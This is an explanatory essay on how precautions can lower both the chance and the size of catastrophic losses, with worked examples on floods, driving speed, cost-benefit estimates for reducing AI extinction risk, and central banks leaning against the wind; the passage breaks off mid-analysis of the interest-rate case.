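# When precautionary measures also reduce the severity of a catastrophe

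## How a precaution changes the chance and the size of a loss

A precautionary measure is an action that someone takes before a possible catastrophe, and it uses up money or time whether or not the catastrophe comes. A town that builds a flood barrier pays for it even in dry decades, and an AI developer that halts a training run for a few weeks loses those weeks even if the run would have been harmless. The measure may make the catastrophe less likely, or reduce the harm if it comes anyway, and many measures do both. The size of the harm matters as much as its probability in deciding whether a measure is worthwhile. A precaution can be worth taking because it reduces the loss, even when the drop in probability alone would not justify it. A
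 precaution that takes little money or time can still be a mistake if it makes the eventual loss bigger.

Driving slowly reduces both the chance of an accident and its severity. If a driver on a residential street needs one second to react, and the brakes then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second (round numbers, chosen for illustration), the car needs about 28 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 13 metres from 30 km/h. If a child steps out 20 metres ahead, the slower car stops in time, while the faster one hits the child at about 37 km/h. If the child steps out only 10 metres ahead, the car hits the child at either speed. The faster car is still travelling at 50 km/h because the driver has not yet touched the brake, while the slower one is down to about 24 km/h, less than half that speed.

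The slower driver arrives later on every trip, including the thousands on which no child appears. Perry (2023), in *Harmful Precautions*, an article on the law of accidents, points out that a lower speed also delays deliveries and emergency vehicles.

### Self-protection, self-insurance and the mixed kind

Economists have had names for the two effects since 1972, when Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker published the article to which *Strategic Risk Reduction* (Chong, 2026) traces this line of work. Self-protection is spending that lowers the probability of a loss, while self-insurance reduces the size of the loss if it occurs. Self-insurance need not involve an insurer or a policy. It is called insurance because it makes a loss less severe for the owner, roughly as a payout would.

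Chong illustrates self-protection and self-insurance with computer security and floods. Firewalls, access controls and training against phishing make a successful attack less likely. Backups and a rehearsed recovery plan shorten the outage after an attack but don't keep the attacker out. For a house near a river, barriers, better drainage and sealed doors are self-protection, while raising electrical equipment off the floor and moving valuables elsewhere are self-insurance.

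Actuaries and health economists make much the same distinction under other names. *Loss of earning capacity in Denmark* (2025), a study of disability insurance, separates frequency risk, the chance of an injury or illness that substantially reduces someone's earning power, from severity risk, which is how much earning power the person loses and for how long. The study also uses the medical terms primary prevention, which mostly targets frequency, and secondary prevention, which mostly targets severity. Duration is easy to forget when thinking of a loss as a single number, but the same fault may cause a power cut of two hours or two weeks.

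Some examples in the literature do not fit neatly into their categories. *Self-protection and self-insurance for general risk models via a BSDE approach* (2025), a mathematical treatment of the same choice, counts reinforced riverbanks and healthier habits as self-protection, which is uncontroversial. Its examples of self-insurance, however, are financial, such as a reserve that the owner keeps for emergencies. A reserve does not reduce flood damage to a house, but it eases the owner's hardship afterwards. Whether that counts as a smaller loss depends on whether one measures damage to property or hardship to people, which differ in most serious catastrophes.

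Driving slowly combines self-protection and self-insurance. Lee (1998), in *Risk Aversion and Self-Insurance-cum-Protection*, observed that many real precautions work in both ways, and gave the mixed kind its name. In models of this kind, one decision changes both the probability and the size of the loss. Chong objects that this ties the two effects together mechanically, and instead lets the decision maker choose the amount of each.

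Doing more prevention can make recovery more expensive, and vice versa, if the two compete for the same IT staff and budget. Each can also make the other cheaper, if a single upgrade lays the groundwork for both. The simplest cost function that Chong uses represents this interaction with a single term, δxy, where x is the reduction in probability and y is the reduction in the loss. The coefficient δ is positive when the two compete, negative when they help each other, and zero when neither affects the cost of the other.

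Ordinary insurance also changes what the owner gains from either kind of spending. Someone whose insurer will pay for the damage has less reason to limit it, so a rise in the price of insurance encourages self-insurance. *Self-protection and self-insurance for general risk models via a BSDE approach* summarises the older finding that more expensive insurance can have the opposite effect on self-protection, leading people to put less effort into making the loss unlikely. One reason is that an insurer who can see the precautions may lower the premium in return, and that discount is worth less to someone who buys less cover.

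This complication often doesn't arise for large catastrophes, because insurance against them is unavailable or insufficient. In *National Adversity*, Ihori and McGuire (2008) extended the two terms from households to whole countries, which have to provide for their own security. Like the owner of the house by the river, a country can choose to spend on making a disaster less likely or on making it less destructive.

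Some economists use the word "precaution" more narrowly. In *Prevention and Precaution*, Courbage, Peter and colleagues use "prevention" for any costly activity that mitigates risk, and keep "precaution" for action on limited information that may become more complete over time. Perry's usage is closer to ordinary speech and covers any measure meant to reduce risk. This broader sense suits the cost-benefit question better, because the same question arises whether the evidence is strong or weak. A speed limit rests on decades of accident statistics and a pause in AI development rests on very little data, but in both cases people give something up before they learn, if they ever do, what the measure achieved.

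### When a measure pays

In the simplest version of the calculation, as in Chong's model, either nothing happens or there is a loss of known size. Let p₀ be the probability of the catastrophe without the measure and L₀ the loss given catastrophe, meaning the harm done if it happens. Let p₁ and L₁ be the same quantities with the measure in place, and let c be the cost of the measure. The expected loss is the probability times the loss, which is p₀L₀ without the measure and p₁L₁ with it.

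A risk-neutral decision maker is one who cares only about expected values, and so regards a certain loss of 10 as exactly as bad as a 1% chance of losing 1,000. For such a person the measure pays if it costs less than the expected loss that it removes:

c < p₀L₀ − p₁L₁

The right-hand side is the benefit, and it splits into two parts:

p₀L₀ − p₁L₁ = (p₀ − p₁)L₀ + p₁(L₀ − L₁)

(Multiplying out the right-hand side cancels the two p₁L₀ terms.) The first part, (p₀ − p₁)L₀, is the value of making the catastrophe less likely, with the loss held at its old size. The second part, p₁(L₀ − L₁), is the value of making the loss smaller. It is multiplied by p₁ because a smaller loss helps only if the catastrophe happens despite the measure.

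Suppose a measure lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 6%, lowers the loss from 1,000 to 700, and costs 50, with all amounts in units of £10,000. The lower chance reduces the expected loss by 4% of 1,000, or 40. The smaller loss reduces it by a further 6% of 300, or 18. The total benefit of 58 exceeds the cost of 50, so the measure is worth taking. Somebody who considered only the probability would have found a benefit of 40 and rejected it.

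The measure breaks even when its benefit equals its cost, or p₁L₁ = p₀L₀ − c. Here, 6% of L₁ must equal 50, so L₁ is about 833. If the measure leaves the loss above that figure, it is not worth its cost. If the loss rises to 1,200, the severity part of the benefit is −12 and the total benefit drops to 28.

| Loss with the measure (L₁) | Probability part | Severity part | Benefit | Benefit minus cost of 50 |
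|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 40 | 18 | 58 | 8 |
| 833 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 0 | 40 | −10 |
| 1,200 | 40 | −12 | 28 | −22 |

The measure in the bottom row still lowers the expected loss, but not by enough to justify its cost. If it were free, it would do harm only if the loss rose above 1,667, where 6% of the loss equals the original expected loss of 100. In general, a measure raises the expected loss if it multiplies the size of the loss by more than p₀/p₁. A measure that nearly eliminates the chance of a catastrophe can therefore lower the expected loss even if it makes the catastrophe much worse, while one that cuts the probability from 10% to 9% raises the expected loss if the loss grows by more than about 11%.

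For the same reason, reducing the loss is worth most where prevention is weak. Reducing it by 300 is worth 30 if the catastrophe still has a 10% chance of happening, 18 if the chance is 6%, and 3 if it is 1%. Spending on prevention and spending on reducing the loss therefore each make the other worth less to a risk-neutral buyer, even when they do not compete for staff or money.

Splitting the 58 into 40 for probability and 18 for severity is a convention. One could instead value the drop in probability at the new, smaller loss and the drop in the loss at the old, higher probability, which would give 28 for probability and 30 for severity. The difference of 12 is (p₀ − p₁)(L₀ − L₁), the product of the two changes, and doesn't belong naturally to either part. The advantage of the first convention is that 40 is the answer one gets by ignoring severity, so 18 is exactly the correction. It is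 also the more cautious way to make a case for severity, since it counts the 12 under probability.

Estimating the numbers takes more care than applying the formula. The loss should include more than money, since the Danish study notes that injury and illness do human and social harm beyond the lost earnings that insurance might cover. The cost of the precaution should include the burden on other people, because a measure can be worthwhile for the person who takes it but not for everyone together. In one of Perry's examples, a driver can spend $50 on a precaution and avoid an expected liability of $500, which is a good deal for the driver whatever the burden on third parties. In Perry's medical example, a ventilator that keeps one patient alive may be unavailable to another patient in the same hospital who had a better chance of survival.

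The rule applies to risk-neutral decision-makers. Risk aversion changes the choice, but not always in the same direction. For measures that reduce both the chance and the size of a loss, Peter and Zhang (2026), in *Risk aversion, prudence and self-insurance-cum-protection*, find that the effect of risk aversion depends on a probability threshold.

### Exposure

Exposure means the people, property or activity that a catastrophe would harm at the moment it strikes. An office district's exposure to an earthquake differs between noon and midnight because different people are there. The loss given catastrophe is roughly the exposure multiplied by the average harm to each exposed person or thing.

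In a valley with 500 houses on low ground, a flood that causes a loss of 2 units per house causes a total loss of 1,000. If the owners raise their wiring and boilers above the water line and the loss per house falls to 1.4, the total falls to 700. The total is also 700 if 150 houses move uphill and the other 350 still lose 2 units each. If either measure also lowers the chance of a flood from 10% to 6%, the reduction in severity lowers the expected loss by 18 (6% of 300), and the lower chance lowers it by another 40 (4% of 1,000). A measure that costs 50 and lowers the chance by the same amount, but leaves the loss per house at 2, is worth its cost only if at least 84 houses leave the low ground.

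Exposure can also grow. If the lower chance of flooding persuades another 100 households to build by the river, the next flood hits 600 houses and does damage of 1,200 (the bottom row of the table), even if it is no deeper than before. This increase in severity comes entirely from how people responded to the measure. A full assessment would also count the benefits the new households presumably get from living there, so the damage figure alone makes the measure look worse than it is.

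When a precaution reduces exposure by keeping people away from something useful, it also means losing that use in years without a catastrophe. A campsite that closes for the wet months has nobody on it if the river rises then, but it loses those months' bookings every year. Both effects come from the same closure, so it is a mistake to count one and forget the other.

### When the average moves and no event has changed

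So far we have assumed that every catastrophe is the same size. Real catastrophes vary, so the loss given catastrophe is an average over events of different sizes. *The insurance of climate-related physical risks*, a review written for actuaries, describes prevention as reshaping the whole distribution of losses, and treats its cost like a premium for reinsurance (the insurance that insurers buy for themselves). When losses vary, the average can change even if no particular event becomes more or less destructive.

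Suppose the valley faces small floods, with an 8% chance and a loss of 500, and large floods, with a 2% chance and a loss of 3,000. The chance of some flood is 10%. The expected loss is 100, with 40 from small floods and 60 from large ones, and the average loss given a flood is 1,000. The valley then digs a drainage channel that prevents three quarters of the small floods but does not affect the large ones. Small floods now have a 2% chance, the same as large floods, so the average loss given a flood rises to 1,750, halfway between 500 and 3,000.

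The average loss per flood rose by 75% after the valley dug its channel, although no flood became more destructive. The average rose because the channel prevented mild floods but not severe ones. This is called the selection effect, a change in the average loss that arises only because a measure prevents some kinds of catastrophe more than others.

The decision rule still works despite the selection effect. The channel removes a 6% chance of losing 500, so its benefit is 30, which matches the fall in expected loss from 100 to 70. But splitting this benefit into a probability part and a severity part is misleading. The probability part is 6% of 1,000, or 60, which is too high because it values each prevented flood at the overall average when the prevented floods were all small. The severity part is 4% of (1,000 − 1,750), or minus 30, which offsets the excess. A reader who saw only the split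 would overestimate the channel's benefit and wrongly conclude that it made the remaining floods worse.

Selection can also lower the average loss per flood. A measure that stops half of the large floods and none of the small ones leaves an 8% chance of a small flood and a 1% chance of a large one. The expected loss is again 70, but the average loss given a flood falls to about 778. The average falls because large floods make up a smaller share of those that still occur, even though no flood is any milder.

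One more quantity separates the two effects. Let M be the average loss that the events which still happen would have done without the measure. Then

p₁(L₀ − L₁) = p₁(L₀ − M) + p₁(M − L₁)

The first term on the right is the selection effect, and the second is the severity effect proper. For the drainage channel, M and L₁ are both 1,750, so the second term is zero and the selection effect accounts for the full −30.

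The change in the average loss per flood and the true severity effect can have opposite signs. Suppose the valley digs the channel and also adopts a building code that cuts the damage from every flood by a fifth. The remaining small floods now cost 400 and the large ones 2,400, for an average of 1,400. That average is 40% higher than the original 1,000, even though every flood has become less destructive. M is still 1,750, which exceeds the new average by 350, so the true severity effect is worth 4% of 350, or 14. Preventing floods saves another 30, for a total benefit of 44.

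The slow driver is in this position too. If half the children step out at 20 metres and half at 10, a driver doing 50 km/h hits them at an average of about 44 km/h. Slowing to 30 km/h prevents the accidents at 20 metres, which were the milder ones. The remaining accidents would have had an impact speed of 50 km/h if the driver hadn't slowed down, so selection alone would raise the average from about 44 to 50 km/h. The average instead falls to 24 km/h because the severity effect is much stronger than the selection effect.

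### Events that shrink below the threshold

"Catastrophe" usually implies a minimum size, which creates a second way to mistake one effect for the other. Suppose the authorities count a flood as a catastrophe only if it does at least 1,000 in damage. There is a 4% chance of a flood that causes a loss of 1,200 and a 1% chance of one that causes a loss of 5,000. The chance of a catastrophe is then 5%, and the average loss given a catastrophe is 1,960.

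A new building code then reduces the damage from every flood by a quarter, without preventing any floods. The smaller floods now do damage of 900 and no longer count as catastrophes, while the larger ones do 3,750 and still count. In the official figures, the chance of catastrophe therefore falls from 5% to 1%, and the average loss per catastrophe nearly doubles, from 1,960 to 3,750. Someone who saw only these figures would wrongly conclude that the code had prevented most of the disasters and made the rest more severe.

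Here the total is wrong too, unlike under selection. On the official count, the expected loss falls from 98 to 37.5, an apparent benefit of 60.5. The true benefit is 24.5 (4% of 300 plus 1% of 1,250). The difference of 36 is the damage that the smaller floods still do (4% of 900), which the official count omits because those floods no longer qualify as catastrophic. Keeping the smaller floods in the sum corrects the error, as does defining the event by its cause (the river passing a certain height), regardless of the damage.

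Whether a measure counts as self-protection or self-insurance can also depend on how the event is defined. *Self-protection and self-insurance for general risk models via a BSDE approach* classes smoke detectors as self-protection because they avert fire damage. But a smoke detector goes off only once something is burning, so it lowers the probability of the event if the event is "the house burns down", and only limits the loss if the event is "a fire starts". Similarly, flood barriers do not stop the river from rising, and they count as self-protection only because the event is defined as water in the house.

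People who disagree about whether a precaution reduces severity may be disagreeing about how large a loss must be to count as the event. This is harmless as long as everyone keeps to one definition throughout. But someone who takes the probability from one definition and the loss from another can count the same benefit twice or leave it out. Value-at-Risk, a measure of risk used in finance, sets its cut-off by probability instead of size. Chong shows that once the chance of a loss falls below that cut-off, the size of the loss no longer affects the measure.

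### The same event, with and without the measure

Selection and thresholds both mislead because they compare one set of events with a different set. The comparison that isolates the severity effect keeps the event fixed: **would the same event, had it struck anyway, have done less harm because of the measure?**

With the precaution, the child who steps out 10 metres ahead is hit at 24 km/h instead of 50. The drainage channel does not reduce the harm from a large flood, which does 3,000 of damage with or without it. The building code reduces the harm from the same event, however the official count of catastrophes changes. In the valley that filled up with new houses, the same flood would have done more harm.

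Keeping the event fixed means keeping its trigger fixed, such as the height of the water or the flaw in a piece of software. Anything the measure may have changed between the trigger and the final harm can still vary, including how many people are in the way, how well they can withstand the event, and how quickly anyone can respond. If a measure postpones an event, the comparison is between the event on its original date and the same event on the later date, and what lies in its path may have changed by then, for better or worse.

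Records of past catastrophes seldom show by themselves whether a precaution has changed severity. At a 10% chance a year, the valley has about three floods in thirty years, and about one after the drainage channel is built. Before the channel, one flood in five was large, so the odds were slightly better than even that three floods in a row would all be small. With only four floods to go on, an observer could easily find an average loss of 500 in the first thirty years and 3,000 in the next thirty, even if severity had not changed. For rarer catastrophes there are fewer records, and for some there are none. The evidence about severity is then mostly about mechanism, such as how many houses stand on the low ground, whether the backups restore the system, or how fast the car is going when the driver first sees the child.

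## Spending to prevent human extinction from AI

If an AI system killed everyone, the death toll would be the same whatever precautions people had taken. The severity part of the benefit is therefore zero, and spending to prevent extinction is pure self-protection, worth (p₀ − p₁)L₀.

### The price of a 1% risk

We can put a figure on L₀ using the value of a statistical life, a measure that US agencies use. It is the amount that a group of people would together pay to avoid one expected death among them. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, the group would pay $10 million to save one life on average. Economists estimate these amounts by asking people, or by observing how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives the US Department of Transportation's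 main figure for 2021 as $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this method to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States, about $85,000. It can exceed a year's income because the $10 million covers the rest of a life, perhaps 40 years. Spread over two decades, $100,000 is $5,000 a year, which is roughly the 5% of GDP a year that Jones says could be justified.

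This 5% is an upper limit, because it is what people should be willing to pay to remove the whole 1% risk. Jones says the figure needs multiplying by the effectiveness of the spending, so a programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth a tenth as much. The $100,000 also involves some extrapolation, since agencies usually measure what people pay to avoid risks of around 1 in 10,000, and a 1% risk is a hundred times larger.

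As a check, Jones points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. A similar sacrifice for a larger risk would be consistent with that response, but Jones concedes it is far from clear that 4% was the right amount.

### How much safety the money buys

In Jones's full model, a representative person divides income between consumption and mitigation for T years. At the end of that period AI either kills everyone or does not. With x as the share of GDP that goes to mitigation each year, the chance of extinction is

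δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α determines how quickly spending removes it. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, the period is ten years, and half the risk is removable. Jones sets α by assuming that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part (the paper calls this fraction ξ). Slides by Jones describe this as lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The assumption is not based on any record of past safety work.

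With these values the model recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones then varies the assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption changed | Best spending (% of GDP a year) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable part | 7.2 | 0.93% |
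| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Future people count, in numbers equal to today's | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in a third, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. When Jones let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

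These results are hard to reconcile with the $100,000 calculation. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. It lowers the extinction risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 a person at $10 million a life. The baseline programme therefore fails the decision rule by a wide margin.

Jones's model appears to mix up its units. In the model, some spending is worthwhile if ξ × T × W is greater than one, where W is the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. At the baseline, this product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. T includes the effect of ten years of spending, but the threshold of one includes only one year of spending. Counting all ten years reduces the product to 0.3 and the best amount to spend to zero, because the first dollar of mitigation buys 30 or 40 cents' worth of safety. With the same correction, the best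 amount would be zero in far more than a third of the simulations.

The case for spending can survive this, but it then depends almost entirely on how effective the spending is. Jones ends the slides with the more modest claim that spending $100 billion, about a third of 1% of GDP, is straightforward to justify. That is roughly $300 per American. At $10 million per life, the spending breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.003 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.997%. The first money spent on a neglected problem might well do that, although it would have to be two to three times as effective as Jones's baseline assumes.

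### Giving up growth and medicine

Slowing AI down is another way to improve safety, but it means giving up benefits the AI would have provided. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone, and asks how large that chance can be before society should refuse the AI.

The cutoff depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If doubling someone's income always adds the same amount of wellbeing (logarithmic utility), the cutoff is around 35%. Most macroeconomists assume that the value of extra consumption falls at least this fast. The cutoff drops to 4.9% with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 and to 1.9% with a coefficient of 3. Even infinite consumption barely raises the last two figures, because wellbeing has an upper limit under those assumptions.

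Longer lives change the result much more. If the AI also halves the yearly death rate, from 1% to 0.5%, the cutoffs for coefficients of 2 and 3 rise to 29% and 26.5%. Years of life gained from new medicine are in the same units as years lost to extinction, so they don't have diminishing returns. A precaution that delays cures therefore leads to deaths, and a calculation that counts only lost GDP will understate the harm.

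The value of what people lose can also move while the death toll stays put. In this model a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption for an average American, and the multiple grows with income, so a richer humanity has more to lose. Time works in the other direction for people already alive. By the end of the ten-year period a 40-year-old has 30 expected years left instead of 40, and Jones's 2025 paper accordingly marks the $10 million down to $7.5 million. (Nick Bostrom's timing model for superintelligent AI gives these passing years a much larger part.)

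### A programme for governments

Shulman and Thornley use the same value of life but start with a list of things to buy. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider nuclear war and engineered pandemics alongside AI. They combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war) to get a risk of at least 17%, or about 1.85% a decade. Since such an event would kill at least five people in every nine, each American has about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next ten years.

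Shulman and Thornley's programme includes vaccine prototypes, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They put the cost at under $400 billion for the decade and assume that the programme lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That saves 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years, as if the whole benefit came at the end, reduces this to $646 billion. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit exceeds the cost even if nobody else is counted. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction, which makes the benefits more than five times the cost.

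The programme passes where Jones's baseline fails because Shulman and Thornley assume that spending is much more effective. The programme's $400 billion is about 1.3% of a year's US GDP. On Jones's baseline curve, that sum would lower the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points, whereas Shulman and Thornley assume a reduction of 0.1 points, over 20 times as much. Some of this difference is reasonable, since public health agencies already know how to stockpile masks and test sewage. But AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the total, so the result is weaker evidence about AI than about pandemics. The 0.1-point figure is also a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a thousand worlds that resemble ours and saying that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. On their cautious figures for everything else, the programme would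 break even if it lowered the risk by about 0.06 points.

### If some people survive

Preparation would have a severity effect if it let some people survive an AI disaster that would otherwise have killed everyone. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg, 2020) divides the defences into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from growing to a global scale, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Extinction happens only if all three fail, so its probability is the chance that a disaster starts, multiplied by the chance that it then spreads across the world and the chance that nobody then survives it.

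Shulman and Thornley give a hypothetical example of an engineered pathogen. It has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and such an outbreak has a 10% chance of ending in existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer laboratory research halves the first probability, and wastewater monitoring halves the second. Whichever measure is adopted first lowers the overall risk by 0.5 percentage points, and the other then lowers it by only 0.25. The decision rule also implies this substitution between prevention and loss reduction.

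If AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and preparation turns a tenth of those cases into disasters that kill half of humanity, a 0.9% chance remains that everyone dies, plus a 0.1% chance that half do. Each person's expected mortality falls from 1% to 0.95% (0.9% + 0.05%). At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $5,000 a person, while preventing the same tenth outright would be worth $10,000. A count of extinctions alone would not show this difference, just as the official count left out the floods that shrank below its threshold.

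Counting future generations narrows the gap. In the last row of the table above, Jones counts as many future people as there are people today and values each of their lives at twice the value of an average American's remaining life. Extinction then costs $30 million per living person, including $20 million for the future people who would never live. The table below applies this valuation to the tenth of cases that the preparation changes, and adds a refuge that shelters 10,000 people out of 8 billion.

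| Who counts | Disaster prevented | Half of humanity survives | 10,000 people survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | $10,000 | $5,000 | about 1 cent |
| Future people too, if survivors always rebuild | $30,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 |
| Future people too, if survivors rebuild half the time | $30,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |

The refuge has almost no value for people alive today, but a great deal if their descendants are counted too. For this reason, Shulman and Thornley class refuges as goods that mostly serve the far future, and argue that governments should fund them only as much as citizens are willing to pay. An average contribution of $5 per American would raise $1.65 billion a year.

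People disagree about how much weight to give the future. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, studied whether the public sees extinction as much worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone. Shulman and Thornley report that 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad without prompting. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when people were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

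Whether preparation could allow anyone to survive an AI disaster depends on how it happens. Jones distinguishes bad actors who use AI to design a lethal virus from a superintelligent AI that is itself the threat. The usual defences apply against a virus. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of which regions could best withstand a global catastrophe, finds that isolation, self-sufficiency in food and good government help against several hazards, and that Australia is resilient to the widest range. The review covers pandemics, nuclear war and large cyberattacks, but not a hostile superintelligence, and it is hard to see how an island would help against an opponent that could search for survivors. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, questions whether nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage could plausibly kill everyone. If the same is true of some AI disasters, the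 loss is not fixed and the $5,000 becomes relevant.

### Guessed probabilities and other objections

Nobody has data on how often AI causes extinction. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and uses 1% to be conservative. Shulman and Thornley note that small changes in wording shifted the answers to an earlier survey by an implausible amount. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, names overconfidence as another possible bias and quotes critics who think the survey's framing reflects the views of people already worried about extinction. Gans, in *i think we will be ok*, noticed that most of the believers in the risk at the conference where Jones presented came from Silicon Valley.

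Jones replied in an interview with Gilson (2026) that a 1% probability is enough to justify economically large action, so nobody has to believe in 90%. This answers critics who think the pessimists exaggerate tenfold, but not those who think the true probability is 0.1% or less. Eliminating a 0.1% risk is worth only $10,000 a person, and at that level optimal spending is zero even in Jones's uncorrected model.

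Lashkari also raises the possibility of planning for the worst probability within a plausible range. This rule seems to favor spending more when applied only to the probability of extinction, but the effectiveness of the spending is uncertain too, and if the worst case is that it does nothing, the rule favors not spending. Lashkari also asks what exactly the investment would be, since most proposals for making AI safer affect how fast companies develop it.

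Both calculations treat extinction as the sum of individual deaths. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, doubts that governments act on this view and tests it using asteroid defence. By her rough estimate, the United States spent at most $3 billion to halve the chance of a devastating impact, which implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of Jones's $7.5 million. This shows what governments have been willing to pay, which may be less than they should. Chevalier suggests that the public may misjudge very small probabilities, and that countries may leave others to pay, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. Countries could have even more reason to leave the spending to others with AI, because a country that ignores the danger also collects the profits. Shulman and Thornley see the shared benefit of protection as a reason for cooperation, since a $1 trillion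 programme too expensive for the United States alone could be worthwhile for a group of countries.

The risk of extinction may also weaken the motive to prevent it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that people who face this risk become more impatient, because they are less likely to see the future they would be investing in. Having children can offset the effect of an individual's own mortality on impatience, but not the effect of human extinction. At the probabilities Jones uses, the effect of extinction risk is small, since a 1% chance that nobody will be alive in ten years reduces the value of anything after that by about 1%. It becomes serious for someone who thinks extinction is likely from several causes at once, and who therefore expects less benefit from removing any one of them.

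## Raising interest rates to prevent financial crises

Raising interest rates to try to prevent a financial crisis weakens the economy a little in advance. A crisis does more damage to an economy that is already weak, so this precaution can make the loss larger if a crisis still happens. The loss from extinction, by contrast, is the same whatever people did beforehand.

Central banks raise their policy rate, the short-term interest rate they control, to slow inflation, and cut it to reduce unemployment. Leaning against the wind means keeping the rate somewhat higher than those two aims require because borrowing or property prices are rising fast. More expensive loans should slow borrowing, and a country with less debt should have fewer or milder crises. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, has argued for the policy, as have officials in Norway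 and Sweden. Its drawbacks are higher unemployment and lower inflation, whether or not a crisis follows.

The two worst American crises of the past century offer conflicting evidence on whether raising interest rates prevents crises. *Leaning Against the Wind and Crisis Risk* (Schularick, Ter Steege and Ward, 2020) recounts that the Federal Reserve, worried about speculation, raised its rate from 3.5% to 6% between January 1928 and August 1929, and that most economic historians think this helped to trigger the Great Depression. In the 2000s the Federal Reserve chose not to use interest rates to restrain a housing boom, which ended in the crisis of 2008.

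### A weaker economy when the crisis arrives

*Cost-Benefit Analysis of Leaning Against the Wind* (Svensson, 2017) gives the most detailed accounting. Svensson measures harm by the unemployment gap, the difference between actual unemployment and the level the central bank would aim for if it ignored the possibility of a crisis. The loss is the square of the gap, so a gap of 5 percentage points is 25 times as bad as a gap of 1.

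In his example, a crisis adds 5 percentage points to the unemployment rate. Raising interest rates to prevent one, known as "leaning against the wind", adds 0.5 percentage points beforehand, and the people it puts out of work are still unemployed when the crisis begins.

| | No crisis | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 0² = 0 | 5² = 25 |
| Leaning against the wind | 0.5² = 0.25 | 5.5² = 30.25 |
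| Extra loss from leaning | 0.25 | 5.25 |

The extra loss is 21 times as large in a crisis as outside one. Even if the chance of being in a crisis is only 6%, the extra loss in a crisis adds more to the expected cost (6% of 5.25, or 0.315) than the extra loss outside one (94% of 0.25, or 0.235). Svensson says earlier studies, including two of his own, overlooked this second cost.

The example fits the decision rule from the start of the report. Leaning causes a loss of 0.25 whether or not a crisis occurs. A crisis adds a loss of 25 under ordinary policy and 30 with leaning (30.25 minus the 0.25 already counted). If the chance of a crisis is 6% without leaning, the policy is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance below about 4.2%. If the added loss had stayed at 25, lowering the chance below 5% would have been enough. Because the loss from leaning persists into the crisis, the policy has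 to reduce the probability by nearly twice as much.

A central bank can't reliably avoid this by raising rates only briefly, because unemployment responds slowly. If the bank raises its rate by 1 point for a year, unemployment peaks about 0.5 points above its normal path in the sixth to eighth quarters, after the rate has come back down. In a shorter account of the work, Svensson uses the example of a crisis in the twelfth quarter. Unemployment is then still 0.3 points too high, so the crisis raises it to 5.3 points above normal instead of 5. The extra 0.3 points add 3.1 to the loss if there is a crisis and 0.09 if there isn't. If the crisis came several years later, most of the extra unemployment would be gone.

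### What a higher interest rate achieves

The policy's value depends on how many crises it prevents and how much milder it makes the rest. Svensson assumes that a crisis starts on average once every 31 years and lasts two years, which gives the 6% chance of being in one at any time. He then traces the effects of a 1-percentage-point rate increase that lasts a year.

To find the effect on the number of crises, he combines two estimates. Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, estimated that such an increase lowers inflation-adjusted household debt by about 1% after two years, and that debt then takes about eight more years to return to its old path. Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor, using data on 14 countries from 1870 to 2008, found that crises tend to follow fast growth in debt, especially growth two years earlier. Together, these estimates imply that the chance of being in a crisis falls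 by at most 0.2 percentage points, with the largest fall about four years after the rate increase. But debt grows faster than usual while it returns to its old path, so the chance of a crisis is slightly higher than normal from about the sixth year. On these estimates, the two effects roughly cancel out over 15 years, so the policy mostly shifts crises from one period to another.

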